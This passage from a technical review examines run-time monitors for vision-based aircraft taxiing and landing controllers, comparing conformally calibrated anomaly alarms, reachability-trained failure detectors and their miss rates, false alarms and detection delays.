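$$\frac{\#\{a \in A : a > a_{\text{new}}\} + U + 1}{|A| + 1} \le 1 - \delta,$$

where $a_{\text{new}}$ is the current score, $U$ is a random number that breaks ties and $\delta$ sets the tolerated risk. With 30 faulty runs and $\delta = 0.1$, the alarm sounds whenever the score is higher than the fourth-lowest in the collection. If a new run comes from the same distribution, the score at its first fault is equally likely to take any of the 31 possible ranks. It falls into one of the four lowest, and the monitor misses it, with a probability of 4/31, or 13%. In general, the chance of a miss is at most

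$$\delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1}.$$

Correlation between frames doesn't affect this bound, because each run contributes a single score.

However, the method needs more faulty runs for stricter limits. A 5% limit requires at least 20 runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 100. Matching the satellite navigation limit of 2 in 10 million for undetected errors would require about five million.

### Misses, unnecessary stops and unfamiliar weather

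The study used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. On average, two-thirds of the runs had clear weather throughout. In the rest, one of seven disturbances, such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur, started 13 to 19 seconds into the run. The disturbance grew over five seconds to a random severity, ranging from barely noticeable to almost blocking the view.

The miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms, meaning stops in runs without a perception fault, were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. About 600 of the 900 test runs would have had no fault, so even if none of them had a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.5% of runs. If a run lasts a minute, that would be one unnecessary stop in a little over three hours of taxiing.

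With the limit set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Sinha and colleagues found that over 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have failed without the fallback. The other stops were unnecessary, though many may have followed a genuine perception fault. These results are the best evidence in this section that an alarm can come in time, because the simulations continued after the alarm and the aircraft actually had to stop.

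The study doesn't report the delay in seconds. Because the disturbances grew over five seconds, an alarm could come several seconds after the onset and still meet the requirement, as long as the estimates stayed within the bound until then. The monitor checks only the current image and doesn't accumulate evidence. This worked here because images that caused faults usually had high reconstruction errors. If some of those images had had ordinary errors, the calibration would have lowered the threshold to catch them, causing more false alarms.

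The guarantee assumes that the weather in operation comes from the same mix as in calibration. If it doesn't, the bound grows by the total variation distance between the two distributions of first faults, a number between 0 and 1. If a fifth of the faults in operation came from smoke, which never appeared in calibration, the distance could be 0.2, and a 10% limit on misses would become 30%. If every fault were of a new kind, the bound could exceed 100% and would guarantee nothing. The monitor might still detect smoke, since the autoencoder learned only from clear images, but the calibration does not show that it would.

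The braking also has to work as modelled, so a slippery runway is covered only if the permitted disturbances allow for it. Once the aircraft has begun to stop, it can't return to normal taxiing. The simulator Sinha and colleagues released can also make a disturbance fade during a run, so it could be used to test when it is safe to resume.

### Detectors trained on failures found by reachability analysis

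A detector that learned from actual runway excursions could ignore harmless perception faults. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) uses reachability analysis to find such excursions without waiting for crashes. It works backwards from the runway edge to find the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all positions and headings from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds.

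To compute the tube, they divided the possible offsets, distances along the runway and headings into a grid of about a million points. At each point they rendered the camera image, passed it through TaxiNet and recorded the steering command. They did this at three airports, by day and by night, under clear and overcast skies. They then took 20,000 random images from each of the 12 conditions, labelled an image as a failure if its position lay inside the tube, and trained a classifier to recognise failures from the image alone.

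They tested it at 5 p.m., a time of day missing from the training data, at the same three airports and two new ones. It caught 90 to 97% of the failure images, and 90 to 98% of all its decisions were correct. It had learned, for example, that TaxiNet mistakes certain runway markings for the centreline by day. It flagged one such image in daylight but not at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

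Gupta and colleagues compared the approach with two common alternatives. The first flags an image when TaxiNet's estimate is off by more than a threshold. It flagged some large errors that did no harm and missed some small ones that led the aircraft off the runway. The second trains five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights and flags an image when their estimates disagree. It missed failures when all five agreed on a wrong estimate, and it sometimes flagged positions where the aircraft was safe. The comparison presents maps of the labels instead of recall figures, so it doesn't show how many more failures the new detector would catch.

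TaxiNet's steering rule helps explain why a large error can be harmless. The controller steers straight ahead when 0.74 times the estimated offset in metres plus 0.44 times the estimated heading in degrees equals zero. If the heading estimate is always off by 7° and the offset estimate is correct, the aircraft settles on a path 4.2 metres from the centreline. This path violates Boeing's requirement, but the runway edge at one of the airports tested is 10 metres from the centreline.

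The fallback is weak because each flagged image lowers the aircraft's speed by only 0.01 metres a second, and the system processes 25 images a second. Even if every image is flagged, an aircraft moving at 5 metres a second takes 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, and after eight seconds it is still moving at 3 metres a second. This is probably one reason the share of starting states that led to failure fell only from 26% to 18% in the analysed test case. Some of the starting states were also so close to the edge that hardly any fallback could have helped. If both percentages use the same eight-second horizon, part of the improvement may come from aircraft that still leave the runway, but after the eight seconds have passed.

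Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on separate images, so the detection delay is unknown. A recall of 95% could mean that every failing run has an occasional missed frame, which would delay the alarm by 40 milliseconds each time. It could also mean that one failing run in 20 has no flagged frames. Most of the errors were near the boundary of the tube, which suggests that alarms would come slightly early or late. But the detector also did poorly on yellow lines, which no training runway had, and an aircraft that follows such a line could go unflagged for its entire run.

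In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), the same researchers replaced the grid with a neural network that learns the tube for several times of day and cloud conditions together. This took about 15 hours for a runway, compared with about 19 for the grid, and they expect the gap to widen for more complex vehicles. They estimate that simulating a million runs one by one would take about 70 days.

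They also set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using only failure images for calibration. If a new failure image comes from the same distribution, the detector flags it with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{flagged} \mid \text{failure image}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This guarantee applies only to a single image. Sinha and colleagues' calibration covers a whole run because it uses one score from each run, taken when the alarm has to come. A reachability-trained detector could be calibrated the same way on complete runs, using the score from the last image at which stopping is still possible.

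### Vision-based landing

Cofer listed the decision to land or go around as a further problem for run-time monitoring. It is harder than taxiing because an aircraft on approach can't stop, and the time available shrinks steadily. The monitors that Dario and colleagues built in 2026 cover approaches from 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the runway. An airliner flying at 70 metres a second would cover 5.6 kilometres in about 79 seconds and 150 metres in about 2. The same detection delay could therefore be harmless at the start of the approach and far too long at the end.

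Dario and colleagues used separate images instead of video, so their study measures accuracy per image and not delay. The test images come from 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The study counts a detection as correct only if it overlaps the true runway by at least 70%, while the usual standard is 50%.

A single rejected image would make a poor alarm on a real approach. If a monitor rejected correct detections in 6% of images, it would make more than one unnecessary rejection every second at 20 images a second.

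A landing monitor would therefore have to combine evidence from many images, which takes time, and neighbouring images of the same runway are very similar. Because of this similarity, Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same group when they divided their training data, so that near-copies of the training images wouldn't inflate the validation results. During an approach, a monitor that rejects one frame because the runway looks unusual will probably reject the next, so waiting for a second or third rejection may not screen out many unnecessary alarms.

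They also describe monitors that use the order of the images, for instance by checking whether a detected runway disappears and then reappears, but they did not include one in their experiment. Measuring such a monitor's delay would require video of complete approaches in which the fog begins at a known time, as well as the last moment the aircraft could still go around safely.
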